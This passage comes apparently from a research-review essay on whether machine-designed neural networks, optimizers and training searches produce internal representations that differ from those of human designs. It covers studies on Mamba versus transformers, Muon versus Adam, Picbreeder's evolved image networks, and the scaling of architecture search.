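Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to digits, another to a particular prefix. For each feature in Pythia, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens. The average correlation for these best matches was 0.74.

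For comparison, the same search between Pythia and another Pythia with a different random start gave 0.76. Even two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia reached only 0.81. Replacing attention with a state-space layer lowered the average match by only 0.02 more than a new random start did. Some individual features changed more, and complex features matched less well than simple ones in both comparisons. Sparse autoencoders also miss part of a model's activity, and that part might differ more between architectures.

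The two models also complete repeated phrases in much the same way. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", both models tend to predict "Curie". In a transformer, one attention head marks each word with the word before it, so "Curie" is marked with "Marie". When "Marie" comes up again, a second head finds the word with that mark and copies it. Mamba has no attention heads. It uses a short convolution to combine "Marie" and "Curie", stores the pair in its running summary, and can retrieve it when "Marie" comes up again.

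Mamba stores the pair one word late, when it reaches the word after "Curie". Wang and colleagues don't know why. The delay is a small example of unfamiliar internals, since the algorithm is the same and only its implementation is odd.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) adds little to the earlier result, though its finding seems stronger. It reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features have a close counterpart in Pythia. But Nagaraj and colleagues counted two features as close if both were active on more than 35% of the tokens where either was active, and they chose this threshold after seeing the scores. The best pair reached only 41%. They also didn't measure how much overlap chance would produce.

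Mamba and transformers do differ in the overall shape of their activity. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) finds that transformer activity stretches along one dominant direction, while Mamba's spreads more evenly. Attention is probably the cause, because in Jamba2, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, the dominant direction gets stronger after each attention layer and fades over the Mamba layers that follow. The hybrids that AIRA-Compose designed mix the same two kinds of layer, so they may well behave similarly.

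This difference in shape seems to matter little for what the models know. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained simple classifiers to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from each model's activity. When limited to the same number of dimensions, the classifiers did about equally well on both models. Removing the strongest directions also hurt both models about equally, so the transformer's dominant direction doesn't hold an unusual share of the facts. Neighbour overlap between the two architectures was high at matching depths. A transformer reached this level of overlap with the fully trained Mamba within the first 4% of its own training, while its overall shape took about 25% to settle.

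### When a shared pattern hides a difference

Number words provide a more controlled test. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained several models with about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens. They examined how each model encodes the numbers from 0 to 999 before any context is added, and in every model they found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These patterns might suggest that all the models had learned about odd and even numbers and last digits.

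Fu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the last digit from each number's code. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 85 on the transformer, 78 on Gated DeltaNet, and around 0 on an LSTM, an older recurrent design. Yet the repeating pattern was stronger in the LSTM than in the transformer.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let a number's code be

$$e(n)=r+Bm$$

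where $r$ is its last digit, $m$ is the number without its last digit, and $B$ is a constant. If $B$ is 0.01, the numbers 4, 13 and 22 get the codes 4, 3.01 and 2.02, and anyone can read off the last digits. If $B$ is 1, all three get the code 4. The part that repeats every ten numbers is exactly as large as before, but the rest of the code now hides it.

The repeating pattern also appears in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text, presumably because people favour round numbers, so it isn't a sign of learning. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn with the same frequencies, the transformer still showed the pattern, but the last digit was no longer readable.

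So architecture can determine whether a network learns something in a usable form, even when the text is the same. But when Fu and colleagues added skip connections to the LSTM, the classifier could read its numbers too. The LSTM differed more because it lacked this one standard part than because it was recurrent, since Gated DeltaNet is also recurrent.

### Reading a question and answering it

Two networks may also encode a question in similar ways and then do different things with it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science and common sense to language models from eight families. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA score between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

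These are raw scores, and models of this size usually have more than 800 units in a layer, so width probably inflates them. Width can't easily explain the drop, though, because the layers before and after the split are equally wide. Usama and Chang conclude that the models read problems in a similar way but reason about them differently. This goes somewhat further than their evidence. They compared activity in the later layers but didn't trace the steps each model took to reach its answer, and two models could take the same steps but store the results differently.

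The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), which also fits badly with the idea that models converge because they get reality right. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed at it have to work alike. They offered this explanation after seeing the result and haven't tested it.

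Surprisingly, training made the models less alike. Models with random weights had an average CKA score of 0.864 with one another, while the trained models scored 0.612. Neighbour overlap also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. Random weights contain no knowledge of the world, so the similarity between untrained models has to come from their shared inputs and the shared design of transformers.

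But another study found the opposite for neighbour overlap. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2, which reads text from left to right, with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions at once. Their overlap was 0.05 to 0.06 before training and 0.18 to 0.30 after. The two studies used different inputs and different ways of summarising activity, which may explain the conflict. Untrained networks may also resemble each other mainly when their designs are nearly the same, as they were in the first study.

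### Moving activity from one model to another

If two models really share a representation, one should be able to use the other's. Cárdenas Piepereit tested this in a way that resembles stitching:

1. A source model reads a question, such as "What is the square of 9?"
2. A small trained network translates the activity in its middle layer into the coordinates of a target model.
3. The target model receives the prompt "Answer:" with the translated activity inserted halfway through its layers, and writes up to 25 tokens.
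4. A program checks which of 20 questions the new text most resembles, according to the target model's own representations.

On its own, the translation picked out the right question 45% to 50% of the time for three pairs of left-to-right models, compared with 5% by chance. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, it did no better than chance.

Inserting the activity was much less successful. Inserting activity from Qwen2 into Phi-3 produced text that matched the original question in 23% of trials, and in none when the activity came from a different question. Even when the text matched, the target model seldom answered the question. For example, activity from the question about 9 squared led it to write about the area of a triangle. For the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the target, the original question was never the closest match to the new text, although the translation had worked just as well.

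The study was small, with 30 trials per pair, and its one positive result was barely statistically significant. The failures with Mistral show that two models' representations can match well without one model being able to use the other's. They don't show that Mistral represents questions in an alien way, because they may come from inserting the activity at the wrong layer or from using a compressed version of the model.

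### Shared data, shared design or shared task?

Networks can resemble each other because they learned from the same data, because they have similar architectures, or because they learned to do the same task. Most comparisons of finished models mix the three. The more informative ones hold some of them fixed:

| Comparison | Data | Architecture | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba (Wang and colleagues) | Same | Different | Same | Features match almost as well as between two Pythias |
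| Transformer and LSTM (Fu and colleagues) | Same | Different | Same | Last digits readable only in the transformer |
| Transformers with normal and randomised numbers (Fu and colleagues) | Different | Same | Same | Last digits readable only with normal numbers |
| Untrained transformers (Usama and Chang) | None | Similar | None | More alike than after training |
| Vision and language models (Gröger and colleagues) | Different | Similar | Different | Neighbours agree more in more capable models |

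Researchers can separate the effects of task and data by labeling the same examples in different ways. One network might sort photos by the animal in them, and another might sort the same photos by whether they were taken indoors. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses this kind of design to vary the task and the data separately. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, who cite the paper, describe overlap in data and similarity of task as the main drivers of similarity between models.

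Diffusion language models illustrate a fourth cause, a shared starting point. They learn to restore a whole damaged text at once instead of predicting the next token. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream-7B, with Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model. LLaDA was trained by diffusion from the start, and its early layers change the representation very little. It kept 94% of its score on school mathematics after losing 6 of its 32 layers, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42% after losing four. Dream-7B started from Qwen2.5's weights, and its layers still follow Qwen2.5's pattern after diffusion training. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also learned from different data, so the diffusion objective may not explain the whole difference between them.

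Pope's argument for a compact set of minds relies on data mattering more than the learning process. The best support for this here is the comparison between Pythia and Mamba, in which a large change of architecture made hardly any difference to the average feature. But the comparison doesn't show whether a change of data would make more difference. To test that, someone would have to train two Pythias on different text and measure their features in the same way.

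The experiments with numbers varied both the data and the architecture, and neither mattered more, since randomising the numbers and switching to an LSTM each left the last digit unreadable. The overall shape of the network's activity follows the architecture almost layer by layer. Pope's claim therefore holds up fairly well for which things a network treats as similar, but less well for how it arranges them or whether the information is easy to use.

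All these architectures are also human designs that work well, and none came from an automated search. Context-First DeltaNet's representations are probably the easiest to predict among the agents' designs. They are likely to be familiar too, because it descends from Gated DeltaNet, whose number codes were nearly as readable as a transformer's. None of these comparisons includes a close relative of the code layers that doubleAI's agent adds during training. The LSTM is a reason for caution about those layers, because the lack of one part that engineers now take for granted changed what it learned.

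## Does the method of training change what a network learns inside?

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and scores can work differently inside if they were trained by different methods. In language models, the known effects of changing the optimizer are mostly differences of degree, such as how evenly a network spreads information. The most dramatic difference is in tiny networks that each draw a single picture.

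### Many solutions with the same score

Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. It has one training example, with inputs 3 and 1 and a right answer of 10. Any weights that satisfy

$$3w_1 + w_2 = 10$$

have a loss of zero, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent always moves $w_1$ three times as far as $w_2$, because its slope is three times as large, and ends at 3 and 1. A rule that uses only the sign of each slope, much as Lion does, moves both weights equally and ends at 2.5 and 2.5. The two networks agree on the training example, but for a new input of 0 and 1, one answers 1 and the other 2.5.

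Adam without its running averages is the same sign rule. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) shows that on simple linear problems this rule tends to keep the largest weight small, as it did here. Muon instead tends to limit how much a grid of weights can stretch any input, so it reaches a different solution.

The solutions in the example all lie on one line, but a deep network's loss also has many separate valleys. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that a network can jump between valleys early in training, and that the optimizer affects which one it ends up in. The architecture determines which functions a network can compute, and the optimizer and the data limit which of those training can reach.

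Pascanu and colleagues also think that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed. They describe one that deliberately gives up some speed. It multiplies each weight's step by the weight's size, raised to some power. If the power is 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same slope. Small weights therefore stay near zero unless the network needs them, and engineers can delete many of them after training with little effect on accuracy.

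### Learning digits in sequence

Pascanu and colleagues tested their idea with Shampoo, another human-designed optimizer. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Shampoo also estimates how changing one weight affects the slopes of others. The researchers expected this to reduce wasted movement. Ordinary gradient descent treats each weight as if the others were fixed, so it tends to overshoot and then correct itself, which disturbs the network's representations.

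In the first test, a small network learned to read handwritten digits three times in a row, each time with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed pattern. Networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Pascanu and colleagues compared Shampoo with AdamW and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They started all three from the same random weights, tuned each optimizer separately, and ended each task when accuracy on test images stopped improving.

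At the end of training, Shampoo had the best average accuracy across the three tasks. Every optimizer had trained on each task until its accuracy peaked, so Pascanu and colleagues attribute Shampoo's advantage to less forgetting. The activity in Shampoo's network also varied along fewer directions, which may have left more room for later tasks.

In the second test, a network learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, without seeing earlier pairs again. When trained with Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate didn't help. When trained with Shampoo, it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs. Different digits also produced more similar activity in the network trained with Adam than in the one trained with Shampoo.

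Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. The tests show that the optimizer can change a network's representations, and that this can affect what happens when the network learns something else. But the networks are very small and their final accuracies differ, so the tests don't show that networks can behave identically while differing internally.

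### Muon and Adam in language models

The comparison between Muon and Adam matters more in practice, because developers have used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. The gradient for a grid of weights is a sum of simple patterns with different strengths. Muon keeps the patterns but makes their strengths equal:

$$\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_i u_i v_i^\top$$

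Here $u_i v_i^\top$ is one pattern of changes to the grid, and $s_i$ is its strength. If two patterns have strengths of 10 and 1, gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first as along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both.

Muon seems to help networks learn rare facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a language model with 160 million weights on facts about more than 200,000 invented people. Some people appeared in the training data much more often than others. Muon and Adam both learned the facts about frequently mentioned people almost perfectly, but Muon did much better on rarely mentioned people. A rare fact contributes only a weak pattern to the gradient, and Muon strengthens that pattern.

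The strength of the weight matrices was also spread more evenly over many directions in Muon's networks than in Adam's. This difference was present from the start of training, which suggests that it isn't only a result of Muon's network learning more, although Muon did reach a lower loss on ordinary web text (3.57, against 3.92 for Adam).

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, looked at activity instead of weights. They used the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions along which activity varies:

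$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the activity's total squared size that lies along direction $i$. Two equal directions give an effective rank of 2. If one direction has 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4.

In a language model with 124 million weights, the effective rank averaged 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. In a small vision transformer, it was 6.9 with Muon and 1.9 with Adam. Networks trained with Muon also handled typing errors and noisy or blurred photos better, and adapted better to new tasks. Ruan and colleagues gave both optimizers the same training budget, but the networks didn't necessarily reach the same loss. Their proof that Muon produces a higher effective rank at equal loss covers only a simplified one-layer classifier.

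Shampoo had the opposite effect in the experiment with shuffled digits, where it lowered the effective rank. This is surprising because Shampoo without its running averages makes the same update as Muon. The running averages may explain the difference, or the result may depend on the network and the data. It seems hard to predict from an optimizer's formula how it will affect a network's representations, so we should be cautious about machine-found rules too. For example, Celo2 borrows Muon's step, but networks trained with it may not resemble those trained with Muon.

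### Equal loss, different skills

Some comparisons come closer to holding performance equal. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples. With each at its best learning rate, the loss followed nearly the same path. But Muon's final weights lay in a flatter part of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. The measured steepness was lower than AdamW's by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8.

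In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for different solutions with the same loss. Ordinary training often adds up the gradients from several batches before changing any weights. Nexus makes a copy of the model and changes the copy's weights a little after each batch, so each new gradient is computed at slightly different weights. It then passes the total change in the copy's weights to the AdamW optimizer as if it were a gradient. On average, this favours weights at which different kinds of text, such as code and mathematics, produce similar gradients.

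The table shows the results for a language model with 3 billion weights.

| Test | AdamW | AdamW with Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text (lower is better) | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44% | 59% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 32% | 40% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 43% | 47% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 32.8% | 29.6% |

These models clearly don't give the same answers. Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so two models can have the same loss and be good at different things. But a search that compares models by loss alone, such as Karpathy's autoresearch, would score these ones almost equally.

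Muon didn't follow this pattern. It raised average scores on such tests by 2.3 percentage points over AdamW, but it also lowered the loss by 0.029, and Chen and colleagues think the lower loss explains most of the higher scores. So Muon's more even representations may matter less for a model's skills than the results on effective rank suggest.

Differences in the weights can still matter when training continues. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* finds that fine-tuning works less well when it uses a different optimizer from the original training. The gap shrinks with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

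### Shared structure or memorised cases

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives a clearer example of networks that perform equally well in training but differ internally. The network in the study has seven input channels and seven output channels, with one shared layer between them. Each input channel has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4. The network must turn each number into a particular list of values, and each number's list is the same for every pair of channels.

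Training used only 14 of the 49 possible pairs. The networks trained with SGD and with a simplified version of Muon both learned those 14 perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers for the other 35, and its shared layer used about four dimensions, one for each number. The Muon network did poorly on the new pairs and used many more dimensions, which suggests that it memorised the pairs separately.

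Dragutinović and colleagues think the order of learning explains this. When gradient descent starts from small weights, the network learns the strongest pattern first and then adds weaker ones. With Muon, the network learns them all at once, so it can fit each case before it learns what the cases have in common.

Something similar happened in a small transformer trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which was not in its training, nearly as well as in steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon couldn't. Making the weights learn in a set order helped with Muon, but changing the order of the data did not.

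A simple structure isn't always the right one, though. In another test, each image of a digit contained an extra pixel that also gave away the answer. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on it less than Muon did and was better at reading digits without it, but when the pixel was bright, SGD learned it first and did worse. Dragutinović and colleagues also compare Muon mainly with SGD, which engineers can't yet use reliably to train large language models, so their results are less informative about the choice between Muon and Adam.

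### Networks that draw one picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give practically the same output for every possible input. Each network draws one picture, pixel by pixel. It takes in a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour.

These are called compositional pattern-producing networks. They are unusually easy to study because the finished picture shows everything the network does, and each unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. Some units apply curves that make regular patterns easy to produce. For instance, a bell curve has the same height at 0.5 and −0.5, so a unit that applies one to the horizontal coordinate makes a symmetrical pattern.

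Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm made small changes to the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. The algorithm could change weights or add units and connections, so networks that started small could grow. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. Nobody set a target, so someone whose egg began to look like a teapot could switch to breeding teapots.

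One lineage led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it calculated. They then gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and used gradient descent to train it to draw the same skull. After 100,000 steps, the two pictures looked identical. (On the original, irregular layout, gradient descent had failed to draw the skull.)

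### Fractured and unified representations

The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues through the later ones, and separate units control the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained one contains irregular patterns that combine into a symmetrical skull only in the last layer.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network uses several unrelated mechanisms for one job, such as drawing an eye, and entangled because things that ought to be separate affect each other. In a unified factored representation, the network has one mechanism for each job and keeps independent things apart.

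A small example shows how fracture can be invisible from outside. Two networks calculate the brightness of a pixel from its horizontal position $x$:

$$f_1(x) = a\,|x| \qquad\qquad f_2(x) = b\max(x,0) + c\max(-x,0)$$

When $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1, the two networks produce the same brightness everywhere. But the first network uses one weight, $a$, for both sides of the picture, while the second uses $b$ for the right side and $c$ for the left. Raising $a$ to 1.5 changes the brightness at $x = 2$ and $x = -2$ from 2 to 3. Raising $b$ to 1.5 changes only the right side, so the picture is no longer symmetrical.

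Kumar and colleagues did the same with the real networks, varying one weight at a time. In the evolved skull, some weights opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and most changes preserved the symmetry, whereas changing a weight in the trained skull produced meaningless distortions. One weight in an evolved apple swung its stem from side to side. In the trained apple, the weights that changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

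The researchers found the same contrast with a butterfly, and gradient descent still produced fractured networks when every unit used a simple cut-off at zero, as in many ordinary networks. They also checked whether the trained skull network had an orderly representation in different coordinates. Redrawing its activity along the main directions in which it varied made the patterns slightly tidier, but neither this nor changing groups of weights in random directions revealed anything like the order in the evolved skull network.

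Their main explanation is again the order of learning. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical first, then came to look like faces, and then like skulls, with each new feature building on the earlier ones. Gradient descent moved straight towards the finished skull and fitted its two sides separately. This fits the experiments on Muon, where learning everything at once also led to separate solutions. But in those experiments SGD found the shared structure, so gradient descent doesn't always fracture what it learns.

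### How far the skull result carries

The evidence is striking but narrow, because it covers only three pictures, chosen from Picbreeder's most notable discoveries, and each network learned only one. Kumar and colleagues judge fracture mainly by looking at the patterns, but they published the results of varying every weight so others can check their judgments. An earlier study led by Joost Huizinga found that well-organised networks were common on Picbreeder. Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley co-wrote both papers.

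The comparison is also probably biased towards the evolved network. The target image was that network's own output, so it already had a neat way of drawing it, while gradient descent had to find one from random weights. The trained network also started at full size, while the evolved one grew from something simple. A network trained to draw thousands of different skulls might learn to use their symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues suggest testing this.

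People also guided the evolution. They tend to like symmetrical pictures, and they could see when a small change turned one recognisable thing into another. Their choices may well have favoured networks whose parts match the way people divide up a picture. The evolved networks are unfamiliar because standard training doesn't produce them, but people can understand them more easily than the networks it does produce. A search that isn't guided by human preferences might find networks that are well organised in ways people can't recognise.

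Picbreeder therefore offers little evidence on whether machine-made designs lead to stranger internals than human ones. It is better evidence of how search with a fixed target differs from search without one. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution to produce fractured representations too when it has to reach a single target. They cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, who used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images without people choosing along the way. Their networks had many more units and connections than the originals. The larger size hints at fracture, but a large network isn't necessarily fractured.

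It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time, as if it had separate procedures for the two. GPT-4 could do both, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether the procedures merged or it kept separate ones that all work.

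Studies of models' internals are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which found that the model had learned many narrow rules for particular squares instead of a few general ones. But unlike with the skull image, there is no evolved model with the same outputs to compare it with.

Most automated searches over AI designs also differ from Picbreeder, which evolved the weights themselves. Architecture search and systems like autoresearch change the architecture or training recipe, then leave gradient descent to fit the weights to a fixed objective. Even if the search had no objective, gradient descent would still have one, and according to Kumar and colleagues, the fracturing happens during gradient descent.

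## Would a much larger search move further from human designs?

More computing power would let a search try far more designs, but that alone probably wouldn't take it far from familiar ones. The extra power would matter more if the search also started from fewer human-made parts, looked for variety as well as performance, or used agents that can work out from theory why a design should succeed. Most of the searches described so far used much less computing than a leading company uses for one large model, so we can't assume that a much larger search would keep producing familiar designs.

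### What a large budget would buy

Training a language model takes roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Reading a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Calculating the slopes takes about twice as much work again, which makes six operations per weight and token.

Suppose a company sets aside $10^{24}$ operations for a search over recipes. It could spend them in very different ways:

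| Size of each run | Operations per run | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90 billion weights, 1.8 trillion tokens | about $10^{24}$ | 1 |
| 10 billion weights, 200 billion tokens | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | about 80 |
| 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | about 8,000 |
| 10 million weights, 200 million tokens | $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ | about 80 million |

Even 80 million runs are very few compared with the $10^{35}$ designs in the NASNet space. A search that draws designs at random and keeps the best of $n$ gains about $\log_2 n$ bits of information, which is 13 bits for 8,000 runs and 26 for 80 million. Picking out one NASNet design takes about 116. Multiplying the number of runs by a thousand adds only about 10 bits, so a random search would hardly benefit from more computing power. A search can learn much more by building on its earlier results than by adding runs,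 especially if it uses gradients or reads the logs of failed runs.

### Many small runs or a few large ones

The 80 million small runs help only if a small network's score predicts how the same design would do at full size. Suppose the full-size quality of the designs follows a bell curve, and the small-run scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with it. If the search picks the top scorer among $n$ designs, the expected quality of its choice is

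$$\rho \times m(n)$$

standard deviations above the average design, where $m(n)$ is the typical maximum of $n$ random draws from a bell curve. That maximum is about 3.8 for 8,000 draws and 5.7 for 80 million. If the runs with a billion weights were perfectly reliable, the smaller runs would need a correlation of about 0.67 to do equally well. With a correlation of 0.5, they would lead to a worse choice (2.8 against 3.8), despite testing 10,000 times as many designs.

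No single correlation applies to all designs, because the value of some ideas changes with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help little or even do harm in small runs, but help more as training compute grows. One example is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its weights for each token. Davidson supposes, for illustration, that it saves 10% of the compute in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and 75% in a run of $10^{25}$. The billion-weight runs in the table use about $10^{20}$ operations each, so a search at that size would show only the 10% saving, which might look like noise.

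Small runs sometimes find things that work at scale. Muon came out of a contest to train a model with 124 million weights as fast as possible, and developers have since used it to train Kimi K2. AIRA-Compose's arrangements of blocks also kept their lead when Meta's researchers made them much larger. But testing ideas in small runs first would rule out any that help only at scale.

One remedy is to test each design at two or more sizes and compare the trends. Suppose a tenfold increase in computing lowers design P's loss from 3.60 to 3.40 and design Q's from 3.70 to 3.45. P is ahead at both sizes, but if the trends continue, Q will match it after another tenfold increase and then overtake it. Testing each design at both sizes takes eleven times as much computing as the small run alone, so the search can test only an eleventh as many designs. A company looking for unfamiliar designs might still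 prefer this, because it could find designs that start behind but improve faster with size.

### What holds a search near known designs

Most searches begin with a design that already works, and language models tend to suggest edits found in human code. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) argues that human researchers also refine existing models and neglect new kinds of algorithm, because they follow trends. A larger search with the same starting point and the same language model would have the same bias toward human designs.

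Standard designs also benefit from years of small refinements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes research by Gundlach and colleagues on five common changes to the transformer and its training, including a new way to encode word positions and a different learning rate schedule. Together, these changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. But a search that compares only scores would still reject a strange design that began 1.4 times less efficient, even if a few years of similar tuning would have put it ahead.

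The same article gives an example of a useful step that such a search would probably have missed. Beyond a fairly short length of text, the original transformer needed so much memory that a chip's arithmetic units would have been almost idle. A 2019 change called multi-query attention made longer texts practical, but the network performed worse than the original on texts of equal length. A search that scored networks at a fixed length would have dropped the idea at once. People kept it because they knew it was meant to allow longer texts, and later versions recovered most of the lost performance.

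AI chips also favour familiar parts, because much of their circuitry is for multiplying matrices and engineers have spent years speeding up the software for it. Suppose a new operation needs half as much arithmetic as attention but does that arithmetic at a tenth of the speed because no chip has circuits for it. It would take five times as long, so a search with a time limit would reject it. A search that counted operations instead would keep it, but it would still be expensive to use.

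Better agents could loosen the software part of this constraint by writing fast code for a new operation as soon as a search proposes it. But they could also tighten it by speeding up the operations already in use. AlphaEvolve made existing attention code 32% faster, which raised the standard for any replacement. Chips change more slowly than software, and companies design them for the networks they expect to run. New hardware that ran other operations faster could lead the same search to different designs.

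Architecture and learning rules may also offer less room for improvement than data does. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public training text from each year. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs used at most $10^{19}$ operations, so the comparison may understate the benefit of model changes that help only at larger scales. If the pattern holds at those scales, a search free to change everything would get most of its gains from data, and there would be little reason to adopt an unusual architecture.

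### Starting from fewer human parts

A bigger budget could also pay for a search that takes less from people. Hannun lists four starting points for building intelligent machines, each with fewer built-in assumptions than the one before:

- **Machine learning.** People design the learning system, and it learns from data.
- **Evolutionary algorithms.** Designs evolve, but people fix the rules for copying, changing and scoring them.
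- **Meta-evolutionary algorithms.** Those rules can evolve as well.
- **Emergent evolution.** People specify only something like a simple physics, and even self-copying has to arise by itself.

Wrong assumptions can prevent intelligence from emerging, so Hannun counts it as an advantage to make fewer of them. The price is computation, because a less constrained search spends most of its time on behaviour of no interest. Hannun uses the history of life to think about this trade-off, and looks for the starting point

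$$S^* = \arg\min_S \left[\,C(S) + T(S)\,\right]$$

where $C(S)$ is the complexity of the most advanced organisms at that time and $T(S)$ is how long evolution took to get from there to human intelligence. Complex organisms are hard to build by hand, and simple ones need a long time to evolve. Hannun puts the best compromise around the first large multicellular organisms, and tentatively favours meta-evolutionary algorithms as their digital counterpart. The complexity estimates are Hannun's own judgement, and evolution has produced human intelligence only once.

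The formula gives some reason to expect larger searches to move away from human designs. As computing gets cheaper, the $T$ term matters less, and the best starting point shifts towards one with fewer human parts. But a search that starts with fewer human parts can still arrive at a familiar design. AutoML-Zero began with empty programs and found gradient descent, although its tasks were tiny.

### Rewarding what is new

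Searches usually keep designs because they score well. Novelty search keeps them because they behave differently from earlier ones. It scores a design $x$ by

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the $k$ earlier designs whose behaviour is closest to that of $x$, and $d$ measures how different two behaviours are. The classic illustration is a robot in a maze that has a dead end right beside the exit. If the search rewards robots for getting close to the exit, it fills up with robots that sit in the dead end. If it rewards them for reaching places where no robot has been, some of them eventually take the long way round and get out.

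In a large space, though, most new behaviour is useless, and a network that gives random answers behaves in a new way every time. Hannun says that an open-ended search needs a way to define and measure "interesting" behaviour, which lies somewhere between the trivial and the purely random. One candidate measure is how far a computer can compress the behaviour, since a constant pattern compresses to almost nothing and random noise doesn't compress at all. Intelligence that emerged with few human assumptions might also have so little in common with ours that people would fail to notice it.

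Quality-diversity methods select for both novelty and performance by sorting designs into cells according to their properties and keeping the best design in each cell. AlphaEvolve's database does this with programs. Suppose the properties are the share of layers that use attention and the amount of memory per token. The search would keep a new design with a loss of 3.4 if its cell were empty, even if an ordinary transformer in another cell had a better loss of 3.1. Later designs could build on the new one.

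More computing power helps these methods in a way that it doesn't help blind search, because they can use the extra runs to fill more cells. Six properties with ten levels each give a million cells. The budget of $10^{24}$ operations would allow about 80 small runs per cell, but 8,000 larger runs would fill less than 1% of the cells. People still choose the properties, so the search looks for variety only in what somebody thought to measure.

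One of those properties could be how a network works inside. Neighbour overlap, which counts how many nearest neighbours two networks share, would measure how far each candidate's representations are from those of a standard model. Running a network with a billion weights on a million tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations, roughly 1/60,000 of the computation used to train it, so engineers can select for familiar or unfamiliar internals with little extra computation. They would need to limit the comparison to networks that perform well, because a network that has learned nothing also has a low overlap with a standard model.

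### Can agents invent a training method?

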